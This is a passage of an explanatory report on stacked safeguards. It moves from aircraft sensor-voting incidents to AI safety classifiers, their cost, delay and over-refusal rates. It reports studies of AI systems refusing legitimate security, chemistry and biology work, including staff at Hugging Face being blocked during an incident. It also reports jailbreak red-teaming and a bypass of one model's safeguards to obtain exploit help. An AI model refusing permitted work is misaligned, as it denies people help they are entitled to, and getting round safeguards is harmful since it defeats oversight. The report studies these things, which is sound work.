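This later sequence is evidence for backup computers as well as against the checks. Elevator control still worked after the checks had ruled out two primary computers for that task. The captain also had standby instruments, which did not show the false changes in speed and height that appeared on the main display. He used them to fly by hand and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

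### Two frozen sensors against one working sensor

The A330's designers had considered what would happen if two angle-of-attack readings were wrong in the same way. The computer would then reject the correct third reading and rely on the other two. The designers judged simultaneous failure of two units or their sensors "extremely improbable", which the certification guidance defined as less than once in a billion flight hours.

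An Airbus A321 had this kind of agreement between wrong sensors on 5 November 2014, on Lufthansa flight 1829 from Bilbao to Munich (Aviation Safety Network, *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*). Its three angle-of-attack sensors had the same part number. According to an interim report by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), two of them stopped moving during the climb, sensor 1 at 4.2° and sensor 2 at 4.6°. The manufacturer attributed this to freezing.

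These frozen readings were plausible and close together. They became dangerous because the angle at which the protection acts falls as the aircraft flies faster. The limit was above the readings at first, but by 08:03:52 it had fallen to 4.2°, which was 0.3° below the value the computer was using. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection began to lower the nose, although nothing was wrong with the wing's angle.

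The co-pilot pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft kept descending, reaching a rate of about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over and pulled the stick all the way back. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below the height it had been approaching. No one was injured, but the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level.

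The computers' voting logic rejected the unit connected to the correct sensor, sensor 3, at 08:04:54. This was about a minute after the protection had acted, so the rejection did not start the descent. Even before then, the computers used sensor 3's reading only for checking. They controlled the aircraft using the readings from sensors 1 and 2 while the units for both were available.

The vote also misled people. A maintenance message pointed to sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its unit if necessary. The crew did so, saw no improvement and turned it back on. The technicians then compared the readings and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. At 08:59, the crew switched off the second unit. The flight controls had already rejected data from the third, so they no longer had enough accepted data to run the protection, which then turned off. The aircraft flew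 normally and the autopilot worked again.

So the crew had to disable a safeguard to stop it from acting when it shouldn't. A month later, European regulators required pilots of this family of aircraft to know an emergency procedure for disabling it. They issued a similar requirement for the A330 and A340, which suggests that they now considered agreement between two wrong sensors likely enough to plan for.

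On an earlier flight near Perpignan, France, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving after water inside them froze, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The water had entered when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier. This was a common-cause failure because the same rinsing affected both sensors.

### Would different sensors have helped?

The Qantas aircraft already had two correct readings of the angle of attack. A sensor of another type would have helped only if the computer had compared its reading with the others at the end of the 1.2-second period. A better selection rule could prevent the false action without an added sensor, and the manufacturer changed the rule. The case is therefore strong evidence against that way of combining sensor readings but weak evidence about using different types of sensor.

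A better voting rule alone would have been much less likely to help on the Lufthansa flight. Two of the three sensors had frozen, and their wrong readings agreed closely. Both readings were too high, so the middle value would also have come from a frozen sensor. The computer needed other evidence that the majority was wrong, such as the fact that two readings had not changed for several minutes while the aircraft climbed and accelerated.

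A measurement that did not depend on a small moving vane might have provided that reason. In steady flight without strong vertical winds, a computer can estimate the angle of attack from the direction the nose points and the direction the aircraft is travelling. The crew made a broadly similar check when they confirmed their airspeed by comparing pitch and engine power with handbook values. Such independent information is a form of diversity, and here it could have helped to prevent both a false trip and a missed demand.

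It is less certain that adding such a measurement would improve safety overall. The estimate would be less accurate in gusts, and designers would have to decide which source to trust when the two disagreed. With only two sources, any voting rule would trade false trips against missed demands. The Lufthansa incident shows a weakness that diversity could address, but it does not test any particular diverse design.

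Ice might still disable a different type of sensor if workers rinsed it in the same way as the two that froze, or if it shared a heater with the other sensors. The one sensor that read correctly on the Lufthansa flight was the same type as the two frozen ones, so identical sensors do not always fail together.

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Investigators examined these flights because something had gone wrong. When a computer discards a bad reading and the flight continues normally, there is usually no accident to investigate. Accident reports can therefore show how voting fails, but they leave out most of the times it works. The ATSB found a gap in the A330's rule but still described the rule as generally very effective.

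Qantas 72 was the only known case in which this design limitation had pushed an aircraft's nose down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Certification guidance allowed failures with "hazardous" effects, such as serious injuries to a small proportion of those on board, no more than once in 10 million flight hours. The ATSB concluded that the limitation was within the permitted range.

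One event gives only a rough estimate. If such events occur at random at a constant rate, one case in 28 million hours is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion hours (a 95% confidence range). The higher rate would exceed the certification limit. The estimate covers only this fault, not all flight control problems or all accidents involving the two aircraft types.

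The ATSB found three known cases of the false spikes in more than 128 million hours of data unit operation, or about one in 43 million hours. An aircraft with three units should encounter the spikes three times as often as an aircraft with one, roughly once in 14 million flight hours. But units also fail in many more ordinary ways, and a computer with only one unit would have less chance of noticing because it would have nothing to compare the unit with. Three units are safer if the comparison stops enough of those failures to make up for the additional spikes.

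Judging the angle-of-attack protection's net effect on safety would also require counting the stalls it prevented. A prevented stall may appear in the flight data only as a brief lowering of the nose.

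## How much do stacked AI safeguards over-refuse, cost and delay?

Data on false trips is much better for AI safeguards than for reactors or aircraft, because a company that runs a chatbot can log every request it blocks. The figures are easy to misread, though, because developers and researchers count refusals in different ways and on different kinds of request.

### How the filters work together

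An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the chatbot's answer. The output classifier often runs while the chatbot is still writing, and can cut an answer off partway. An exchange classifier reads the request and answer together, which helps when neither looks harmful alone. All three are usually language models trained to judge text.

As a chatbot processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called internal activations. A simple probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange is. Because the chatbot calculates the activations anyway, running the probe adds almost no computation.

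Under the simplest rule, any one classifier can block a request. Suppose a developer adds ten classifiers that each wrongly block 0.5% of legitimate requests, independently of one another. The chance that all ten let a legitimate request through is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95.1%, so together they wrongly block about 4.9%, or one in 20, compared with one in 200 for a single classifier. If all ten wrongly blocked the same requests, the total would stay at 0.5%. The developer could also hold the total at 0.5% by adjusting each classifier to wrongly block only 0.05%, but each would then miss more harmful requests.

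Developers can average the classifiers' scores and block only if the average passes a limit, rather than let each classifier block an exchange on its own. Or they can build a cascade, in which a first classifier checks everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a second, which decides whether to refuse. A cascade resembles "both of two" voting, since the system refuses only if both classifiers flag the exchange. But a harmful exchange that the first classifier doesn't flag never reaches the second, so developers set the first to flag far more than they intend to refuse.

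### Anthropic's first classifiers

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put an input classifier and an output classifier around a Claude model, either of which could block an exchange. They trained the classifiers on examples that another model generated from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

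An early version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered them up to $15,000 if they succeeded. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their reports contained reasonably detailed answers to all ten test questions.

A later version guarded only against chemical weapons and was far less strict. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could be about 0.2 to 0.6 points. In automated tests, the guarded chatbot refused 95% of attacks unlike those in its training data, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone.

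The 3,000 hours of human attacks were therefore on a version that refused 44% of traffic, while the 0.38 points come from a different version that refused few requests and faced automated attacks. Both results are useful, but they don't show that a single system withstood thousands of hours of human attack while rarely refusing legitimate requests.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added to the early version. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, about 14% succeeded against the chatbot's own safety training, 2% succeeded once an input classifier was added, and 0.5% succeeded with both an input and an output classifier. The output classifier added less than the input classifier, a drop of 1.5 percentage points compared with 12, but it still stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The two classifiers were not very diverse, since Anthropic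 built both from the same model and they differed mainly in the text they read.

One report at first looked like a complete success for the attacker. The cause turned out to be a fault in the connection between the output classifier and the chatbot. The classifier correctly flagged the answer, but the system could still send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) afterward.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the later version added 23.7% to the cost of computing an answer, based on model prices and the average length of real conversations. Requests averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. The two classifiers used models of the same size, so nearly all the extra cost must have come from the input classifier rereading the requests, which made up about 97% of the text.

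### Putting a cheap probe first

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this overhead. The company first replaced the input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, then split the job between a small classifier and a larger one in a cascade. In the final design, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from a small Claude model. The system then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, and refuses if the result is too high.

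They ran the final design alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system classifies real traffic but its decisions don't reach users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

Only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe flagged would have ended in a refusal, so refusals would have been about 110 times as common if the probe could block exchanges on its own at the same setting. A developer who let the probe do this would make it less sensitive, and it would then miss more attacks.

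In the earlier cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. The total was therefore 1/3 + 1/10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of the traffic, the total falls to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues also report an eightfold saving.

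| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by paid attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

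The 3.5% is a share of the previous classifier system's cost, not of the cost of running the chatbot. If the previous system added 23.7% to the chatbot's cost, as in the 2025 study, the new one would add about 0.8%. This conversion is rough because the previous system in the 2026 comparison used a different output classifier and guarded a different model from those in the 2025 study.

Giving a layer enough information to judge well can matter more than adding another layer. In the table, the single exchange classifier, which read both sides of the conversation, refused about half as much traffic as two classifiers that each read one side, and attackers found fewer serious weaknesses in it. It cost 50% more to run than the pair.

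Attackers found too few weaknesses to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system had been no better than the last generation, they would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, but one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the chatbot, the test questions and the rewards between some of the trials.

### Did the probe's different design help?

Cunningham and colleagues directly compared a diverse layer with a similar one by pairing a classifier with either a probe or a smaller classifier. They adjusted every arrangement to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then tested each on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat Anthropic's safeguards.

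Pairing a classifier with a probe let fewer attacks through than pairing two classifiers, and it cost less to run. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Both pairs had the same refusal rate on WildChat, so the gain did not come from refusing more. This is good evidence that adding a different kind of detector can catch attacks that adding a similar one would miss.

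The researchers chose each pair's weighting using the same attacks they then tested it on, which tends to make the result look better than it is. They also trained the probe on the same examples as the classifiers, so all the detectors may miss the same attacks.

Used alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. In the table, the cascade with a probe refused 0.050% of traffic and the cascade without one refused 0.036%, a difference of 14 in every 100,000 queries. Some of that difference may be because the two cascades were measured on different chatbots and in different periods. Still, systems that refuse general conversations at the same rate can refuse scientists' requests at different rates.

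### Why 0.38% and 0.05% are not comparable

Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% they report for the previous generation on real traffic. They contrast it with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold.

The two figures measure different things. The 0.38 is the increase in refusals over the chatbot's own in a sample of whole conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the classifiers flagged. A conversation may contain dozens of queries, and one blocked query may be enough to count the whole conversation as refused. The 2025 version covered only chemical weapons, and the 2026 version also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

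Both figures may include refusals of harmful requests, so neither is exactly an over-refusal rate. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a post about both systems, describes the 0.38 points as refusals of harmless queries, but the sample was random traffic. For the 2026 system, the classifiers' false refusal rate was at most 0.05%, not counting the chatbot's own refusals.

A rate per query also gives little idea of what a user experiences. If refusals were random, at a rate of 0.05% someone who sends 20 queries a day would be refused about once in 100 days, and an AI agent that needs 200 exchanges to finish a job would have about a 10% chance of being interrupted. But refusals cluster around certain subjects, so most users will probably never see one while a few see many.

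The figures have little outside confirmation. Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside groups attacked versions of the classifiers, but the refusal rates and costs come from Anthropic's own traffic and systems. A leading machine-learning conference published *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), so reviewers judged the methods, but they would not normally be able to repeat measurements on a company's private traffic.

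### Four guards with a veto each

Researchers outside the large companies have tested safeguards that anyone can install. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried 15 defences, alone and in combination, against 19 types of attack. When they combined guards, their term for classifiers and similar filters, any one guard could reject a request.

They measured how often a judge model preferred the chatbot's answers to another model's on ordinary instructions, and reported the percentage change in that win rate. Refusals were not their main measure, but a rejected request lowers the score because it produces a useless answer.

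Used alone, four input guards lowered this measure of quality by 0.8%, 6.7%, 8.9% and 9.6%. Together they lowered it by 11.5%, compared with about 26% if every guard had rejected different requests. The average reduction in successful attacks rose from 79.9% with the best single guard to 95.4% with all four.

The four guards were fairly diverse. Three were classifiers of different designs, with 86 million to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The fourth was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. If each guard had rejected harmless requests independently, the combined loss of quality would have been about 24%, more than twice the actual loss, so the guards evidently rejected many of the same ones.

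The guards overlapped much less in what they missed. By a similar rough calculation, 2.2% of previously successful attacks would still get through if the guards failed independently, and the actual figure was 4.6%. The diverse device in the pressure vessel example shared few errors of either kind with the main safeguard. The results for these guards suggest that text may be a more favourable case, because a harmless question with alarming words may trigger every guard while a given attack gets past only some of them.

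Adding the guards one at a time, starting with the best, shows where the gains ran out.

| Input guards in use | Reduction in successful attacks | Loss of answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 79.9% | 9.6% |
| WildGuard and Prompt Guard 2 | 86.7% | 9.6% |
| The same two and GPT-OSS-safeguard | 94.2% | 9.9% |
| The same three and a perplexity filter | 95.4% | 11.5% |

The second and third guards stopped many more attacks with almost no further loss of quality. The perplexity filter was not a good addition, even though its design was the most unusual of the four. It improved protection by 1.2 points but reduced quality by 1.6 points. Used alone, it stopped only 19.2% of attacks, by far the fewest of the four.

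Small differences in these scores may be measurement error. The perplexity filter, WildGuard and Prompt Guard 2 together lowered quality by 12.1%, but when the fourth guard was added, the measured drop was 11.5%. A further guard with a veto cannot restore an answer that another guard has blocked, so the measurements must be off by at least about half a point.

Luo and Han found the same overlap among guards that check answers. The separate quality losses from four output guards add up to 26.6%, but together the guards lowered quality by only 9.1%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the chatbot, the strictest guard reduced the score from 79.7 to 70.7, and adding the other three left it at 70.7. Any harmless answers those three rejected must have already been rejected by the strictest guard or would have lost the comparison anyway.

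The protection figures need more caution than the quality figures. Luo and Han measured the reduction in successful attacks on two old chatbots, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, because newer ones already resist too many attacks to give a clear comparison. They also chose attacks based on how well those attacks worked on unguarded chatbots. An attacker who knew about the guards could prepare for them, so the 95.4% figure may overstate the protection.

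### Defences that refuse more together than apart

When separate guards judge the same text and any one of them can block it, their combined false refusals cannot exceed the sum of their individual ones. This limit does not apply to defences that change the chatbot itself. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such defences on LLaVA-1.5, an older model that answers questions about pictures.

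On a benchmark of harmless questions that may look harmful, the larger of two versions of the model answered 96% without any added defence. A written reminder to behave responsibly reduced this to 92%, and extra safety training reduced it to 88%. Using both reduced it to 62%, a drop of 34 percentage points, compared with drops of 4 and 8 points when each was used alone.

This is probably because both defences made the same model more likely to refuse. Each alone caused few refusals of harmless questions, but their effects added up. The drop was even larger in the smaller version of the model when Long and colleagues combined a reminder with a method that replaced each picture with a written description. The model answered 96% of the questions with the reminder alone, 94% with the descriptions alone, and only 16% with both.

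The effect varied with the questions. On a second benchmark, the larger model with both the reminder and the safety training still answered 96% of harmless questions, almost the same as without them. Some other combinations also added few refusals on the first benchmark. The models are old and none of these tests included a separate classifier, so the results are weak evidence of how often current chatbots refuse. But they show that developers can't predict the refusals of a combined system by adding up tests of its parts, at least when the parts act on the same model.

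### How long do users wait?

Extra computing doesn't have to cause an equal delay, because a company can run an input classifier while the chatbot starts work, or have an output classifier check each word as it appears. Both Anthropic studies mainly report how much extra computing the classifiers use rather than how much delay they add.

Luo and Han measured the delay for three combinations that they recommend, though not for the set of four input guards. They used a small chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, on a single powerful graphics processor:

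- Two input guards added no measurable delay (the average answer came 0.02 seconds sooner).
- Two input guards and two output guards added 0.48 seconds.
- Two input guards, a written safety reminder and three output guards added 2.16 seconds.

The slowest combination includes a guard that writes out its reasoning before it decides, which probably explains much of the difference. Rejecting a request can also save time, because the chatbot does not have to answer it.

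These guards are large compared with the chatbot they protect, which has only 8 billion parameters. The guards in the slowest combination have 43.1 billion in total. With a much larger chatbot, the same guards would increase the waiting time by a smaller proportion. But delays add up when an AI agent makes many calls in a row. Over 200 calls, a delay of 0.48 seconds per call adds up to about a minute and a half, and a delay of 2.16 seconds adds up to about seven minutes.

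A check that is too quick can also fail, because an output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 answers to attempted attacks and cut off each blocked answer where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or about 1.2%, the user would already have received harmful information. A reactor protection system that acts too late fails in the same way. Holding back the whole answer until the check is complete would prevent this failure, but every user would have to wait.

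Cost and delay affect net safety mainly by influencing whether a company uses a safeguard at all. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and refusal rate of the 2025 classifiers made them less practical to deploy.

### What borderline prompts leave out

Researchers often measure over-refusal with borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Testing with these prompts quickly reveals whether a classifier reacts to single words. Ordinary traffic contains too few of them to reveal this as quickly.

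Luo and Han tested their recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 250 such prompts from the XSTest benchmark. Neither model rejected any of the prompts without guards. The rejection rate was 1.2% with two input guards and between 7.2% and 8.0% with the larger combinations.

The two input guards rejected the fewest borderline prompts, but they lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 6.3% on one model and 10.1% on the other. The larger combinations lowered it by at most 2.5%, and one slightly raised it. Luo and Han suggest that the written reminder in that combination may have led to clearer answers. A developer who chose guards by their XSTest results alone would have picked the ones that lowered the quality of ordinary answers most.

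Borderline benchmarks also don't measure how common borderline requests are. If one request in 1,000 is borderline and a guard rejects 8% of those, it blocks only 0.008% of all traffic. Test prompts are also usually short, while the requests in Anthropic's sample averaged about 19,300 tokens. A classifier may flag something in a long request that wouldn't appear in a one-sentence test.

Current models may do too well on some older over-refusal tests for those tests to tell them apart. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal collections "close to saturated". That is encouraging, but developers can train models on well-known public prompts, so good results there may not carry over to other requests.

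Tests also differ in whether they count blocks by a provider's classifiers as refusals. The Door-in-the-Face study recorded these blocks separately from the model's own refusals, while *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on 141 biological research prompts, counts both as refusals. The same chatbot could therefore look permissive in one study and strict in the other. RefusalBench also includes 15 separate prompts that a model should refuse, because a model could get a low refusal rate by answering everything.

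### Who receives the refusals?

A low overall refusal rate can hide heavy blocking of a small group. If biologists working on dangerous microbes sent one in every 1,000 queries a system received, the system could block half of their queries and nobody else's and still have a refusal rate of 0.05%. If they stopped using it, the rate would fall and the system would appear to have improved.

The 2025 Anthropic study provides some evidence of this for chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the chatbot itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added on general traffic. The classifiers also made more errors on harder questions, wrongly flagging 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a graduate-level test.

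Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests the small ones were not good enough at chemistry. A better classifier could therefore reduce false refusals for chemists without letting more attacks through. But it would cost more, and a company that looked only at its average refusal rate would see little reason to pay for it.

Sometimes the blocking is deliberate. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that recent models such as Claude Fable 5 have safeguards that reject all queries about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards "out of an abundance of caution" and acknowledged how hard it is to tell harmful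 intentions from legitimate ones in biology. A vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may ask the same question, so a classifier that sees only the text must refuse both or answer both. Security staff face a similar problem when they ask a chatbot to analyse malicious software, because the code they want to stop looks the same as the code an attacker wants to use.

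## Can a false refusal by an AI system make people less safe?

Most false refusals waste a little of somebody's time. They can do much more harm when the person is using the AI system to stop something dangerous, such as an attack on a computer network. The refusal then weakens the person's defences, so a false trip in one system can contribute to a missed demand in another.

### The refusals at Hugging Face

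This happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems. The company's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. To work out what the intruder had done, staff wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, identify the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

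They first sent the work to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Low average refusal rates on ordinary traffic are a poor guide to how a classifier will treat a log like this.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, without the filters that a provider puts around a hosted model. With GLM-5.2, the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the logged credentials inside the company.

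### How much harm did the refusals do?

The disclosure is good evidence that safeguards can block legitimate work in an emergency, but much weaker evidence that the refusals made anyone less safe. Hugging Face does not say how many requests failed, how long staff kept trying, or whether the intruder did anything that a faster analysis would have prevented. If the reported hours include the failed attempts, the delay lasted hours at most.

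Staff at a company without a usable alternative could have lost days reading the log by hand. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because its business is built around open models. It advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves chosen and tested before an incident.

The case also cannot show that stacking safeguards caused the problem. Hugging Face does not say whether the block came from a model's own training, an input classifier or some other filter, and one badly tuned safeguard would have been enough to cause it. The company also does not name the providers, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out. Platformer's newsletter article *A big week for AI denialism* named OpenAI and Anthropic, but the disclosure is not specific enough to support that.

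Hugging Face has a commercial interest in how people interpret the case. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already spoken out against restricting open models. David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, cited the incident as a reason not to limit American models. Hugging Face was more careful in its disclosure, writing that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

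Hugging Face argued that attackers have an advantage because no usage policy binds them. It did not yet know which model the intruder had used, and wrongly suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities, for which it had reduced their safeguards. The case is therefore not an example of a criminal choosing a less guarded model.

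OpenAI did not address the blocked requests in its announcement, but it added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users and encouraged other defenders to apply.

### How often do models refuse defensive work?

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024 refused requests, using 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

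The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The zero for log analysis seems to conflict with what happened at Hugging Face, probably in part because of how the researchers sorted the prompts. They assigned each prompt to the first matching category on a list that ended with log analysis, so a question about a log that mentioned malicious software counted as malware analysis.

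The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. However, they were responding to more than these words. Campbell and colleagues scored 0.83 when they predicted refusals from the overall meaning of a prompt, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.57 when they used only the suspicious words and any claims of authorisation.

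The models refused more often when a prompt said the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of those without. The rate reached 50% when a prompt had both a claim of authorisation and a suspicious word, but judging by the published percentages, only about ten prompts had both. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

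Some of the refusals were reasonable, given the information available to the model. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student wanted it for training, but an intruder could use the same program.

The refusal counts are uncertain. A program looked for phrases such as "I can't help" or "potentially harmful", so it could mistake a useful answer with a warning for a refusal. In a check of 200 responses, it found refusals in 50%, while human readers found them in 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds, but this does not necessarily follow, because flagged responses made up half of the check and only about an eighth of the full set. The reported 80% agreement implies that about 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals and about 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were. If those error rates apply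 to the full set, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel and the true rate is still about 12%.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) compared safety-trained models with versions of the same models modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Both versions usually answered questions about software weaknesses. The safety-trained version was often better at simple diagnosis when the request used neutral wording, but the modified version did comparatively better when the request mentioned security or required working repairs. A defender who switches to a model with refusals removed may therefore get worse help with some tasks.

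### Refusals in biology and medicine

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on the same systems, using 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task was a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. One hazardous task was a request for help producing an unnamed protein, and the system had to examine an attached file to discover that it was a toxin.

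The researchers ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often.

That reversal is partly a result of how the test was designed. The routine tasks were generally full of alarming words, and the researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid them. So the rates do not show how often a working biologist would be refused, and some developers may have good reasons to refuse some of the routine tasks. But the test shows that a filter that reacts mainly to the wording of a request can block routine work while allowing hazardous work. A stricter setting would block more antivenom research and might still miss the toxin in the file.

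Most refusals came from the providers' filters rather than the models. The filters around GPT-5.5, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. When a filter blocks a task first, the model can't examine the biology. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised slightly more of the hazards, but this result is tentative because the filters blocked so many runs.

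More refusals do not always bring more protection. *RefusalBench* compared how often models refused similar requests about harmless human proteins and about proteins from dangerous organisms. The gap between the two rates was 65% smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, and the newer model was no better at detecting the high-risk requests. Refusals of dangerous and harmless requests often rise together, but *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, found that developers can increase refusals of dangerous biology questions without blocking more harmless ones.

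When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a broad filter blocked almost all biology queries, including ordinary medical questions, and a less capable Claude model answered them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these substitutions by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now helps with more everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means, but not with professional work in virology or toxicology.

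The 85% figure suggests that the first filter was much broader than it needed to be, at least once Anthropic had time to build a better one. We can't tell from it whether anyone's health suffered. People still got an answer from a capable model, and Anthropic says the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months. Compared with a delay, even the original filter may have given users more help with other subjects while denying them little in biology.

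### Where do blocked users go?

Someone who meets a refusal can reword the request, do the work by hand or give up. They can also take the request to a model with fewer safeguards, as Hugging Face did.

Less guarded models are easy to find. On the *RefusalBench* prompts that every model should refuse, eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the time, but three, from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, each refused only one of 75 attempts. Open-weight models can have safeguards too. GLM-5, an earlier relative of the model that Hugging Face used, refused 55 of 75 attempts. But a user who controls an open-weight model can remove its tendency to refuse, as the models in *Beyond Refusal* show.

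When a refusal drives a user to another model, the original provider also can no longer monitor them. Platformer notes that the company behind a closed model can suspend an attacker's account or report it to the police, which is impossible when the attacker runs an open model privately. Honest users may benefit from not being monitored. Hugging Face, for example, was glad to keep its credentials away from outside companies.

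Displacement could make refusing malicious requests worse than answering them if enough of the people refused get help elsewhere. Suppose a provider that answered every malicious request would still stop 10% of the people making them by reviewing their accounts. If it refused them all instead, they would do harm only if they got equivalent help elsewhere, so refusing would reduce harm if fewer than 90% of them did. If the other model were only half as useful to them, refusing would reduce harm even if all of them switched.

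So displacement rarely makes refusing a real attacker harmful on balance, but it can greatly reduce the benefit. With no displacement, the refusals in this example prevent harm by 90% of the attackers. If 80% of all the attackers are refused but find equivalent help elsewhere, the refusals prevent harm by only 10%, while every false refusal hurts legitimate users as much as before. A safeguard is therefore easiest to justify when it restricts access to an ability that other models do not have.

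In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same weaknesses and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

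The classifier probably gave little protection against that task. Blocked requests even went to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had a reason to play down the problem, because the controls had taken its product off the market. But its argument for strict classifiers does not depend on this task alone. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a person who gets slightly past the limit still does not reach anything dangerous. Engineers do the same when they set a pressure switch to act well below the bursting point. This safety margin is a choice about one safeguard's limit, and it would raise false trips even in a system with a single layer.

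Passing blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them may also limit displacement. The user still gets some help, so they have less reason to leave, and the provider can still see how people use its service.

### Attackers who were stopped or slowed

The benefits of refusals are much harder to count than the harms, because a defender who is refused can complain in public, while an attacker has good reason to keep quiet. The provider may have records of both requests but no way to tell from them which person meant harm or what either did next.

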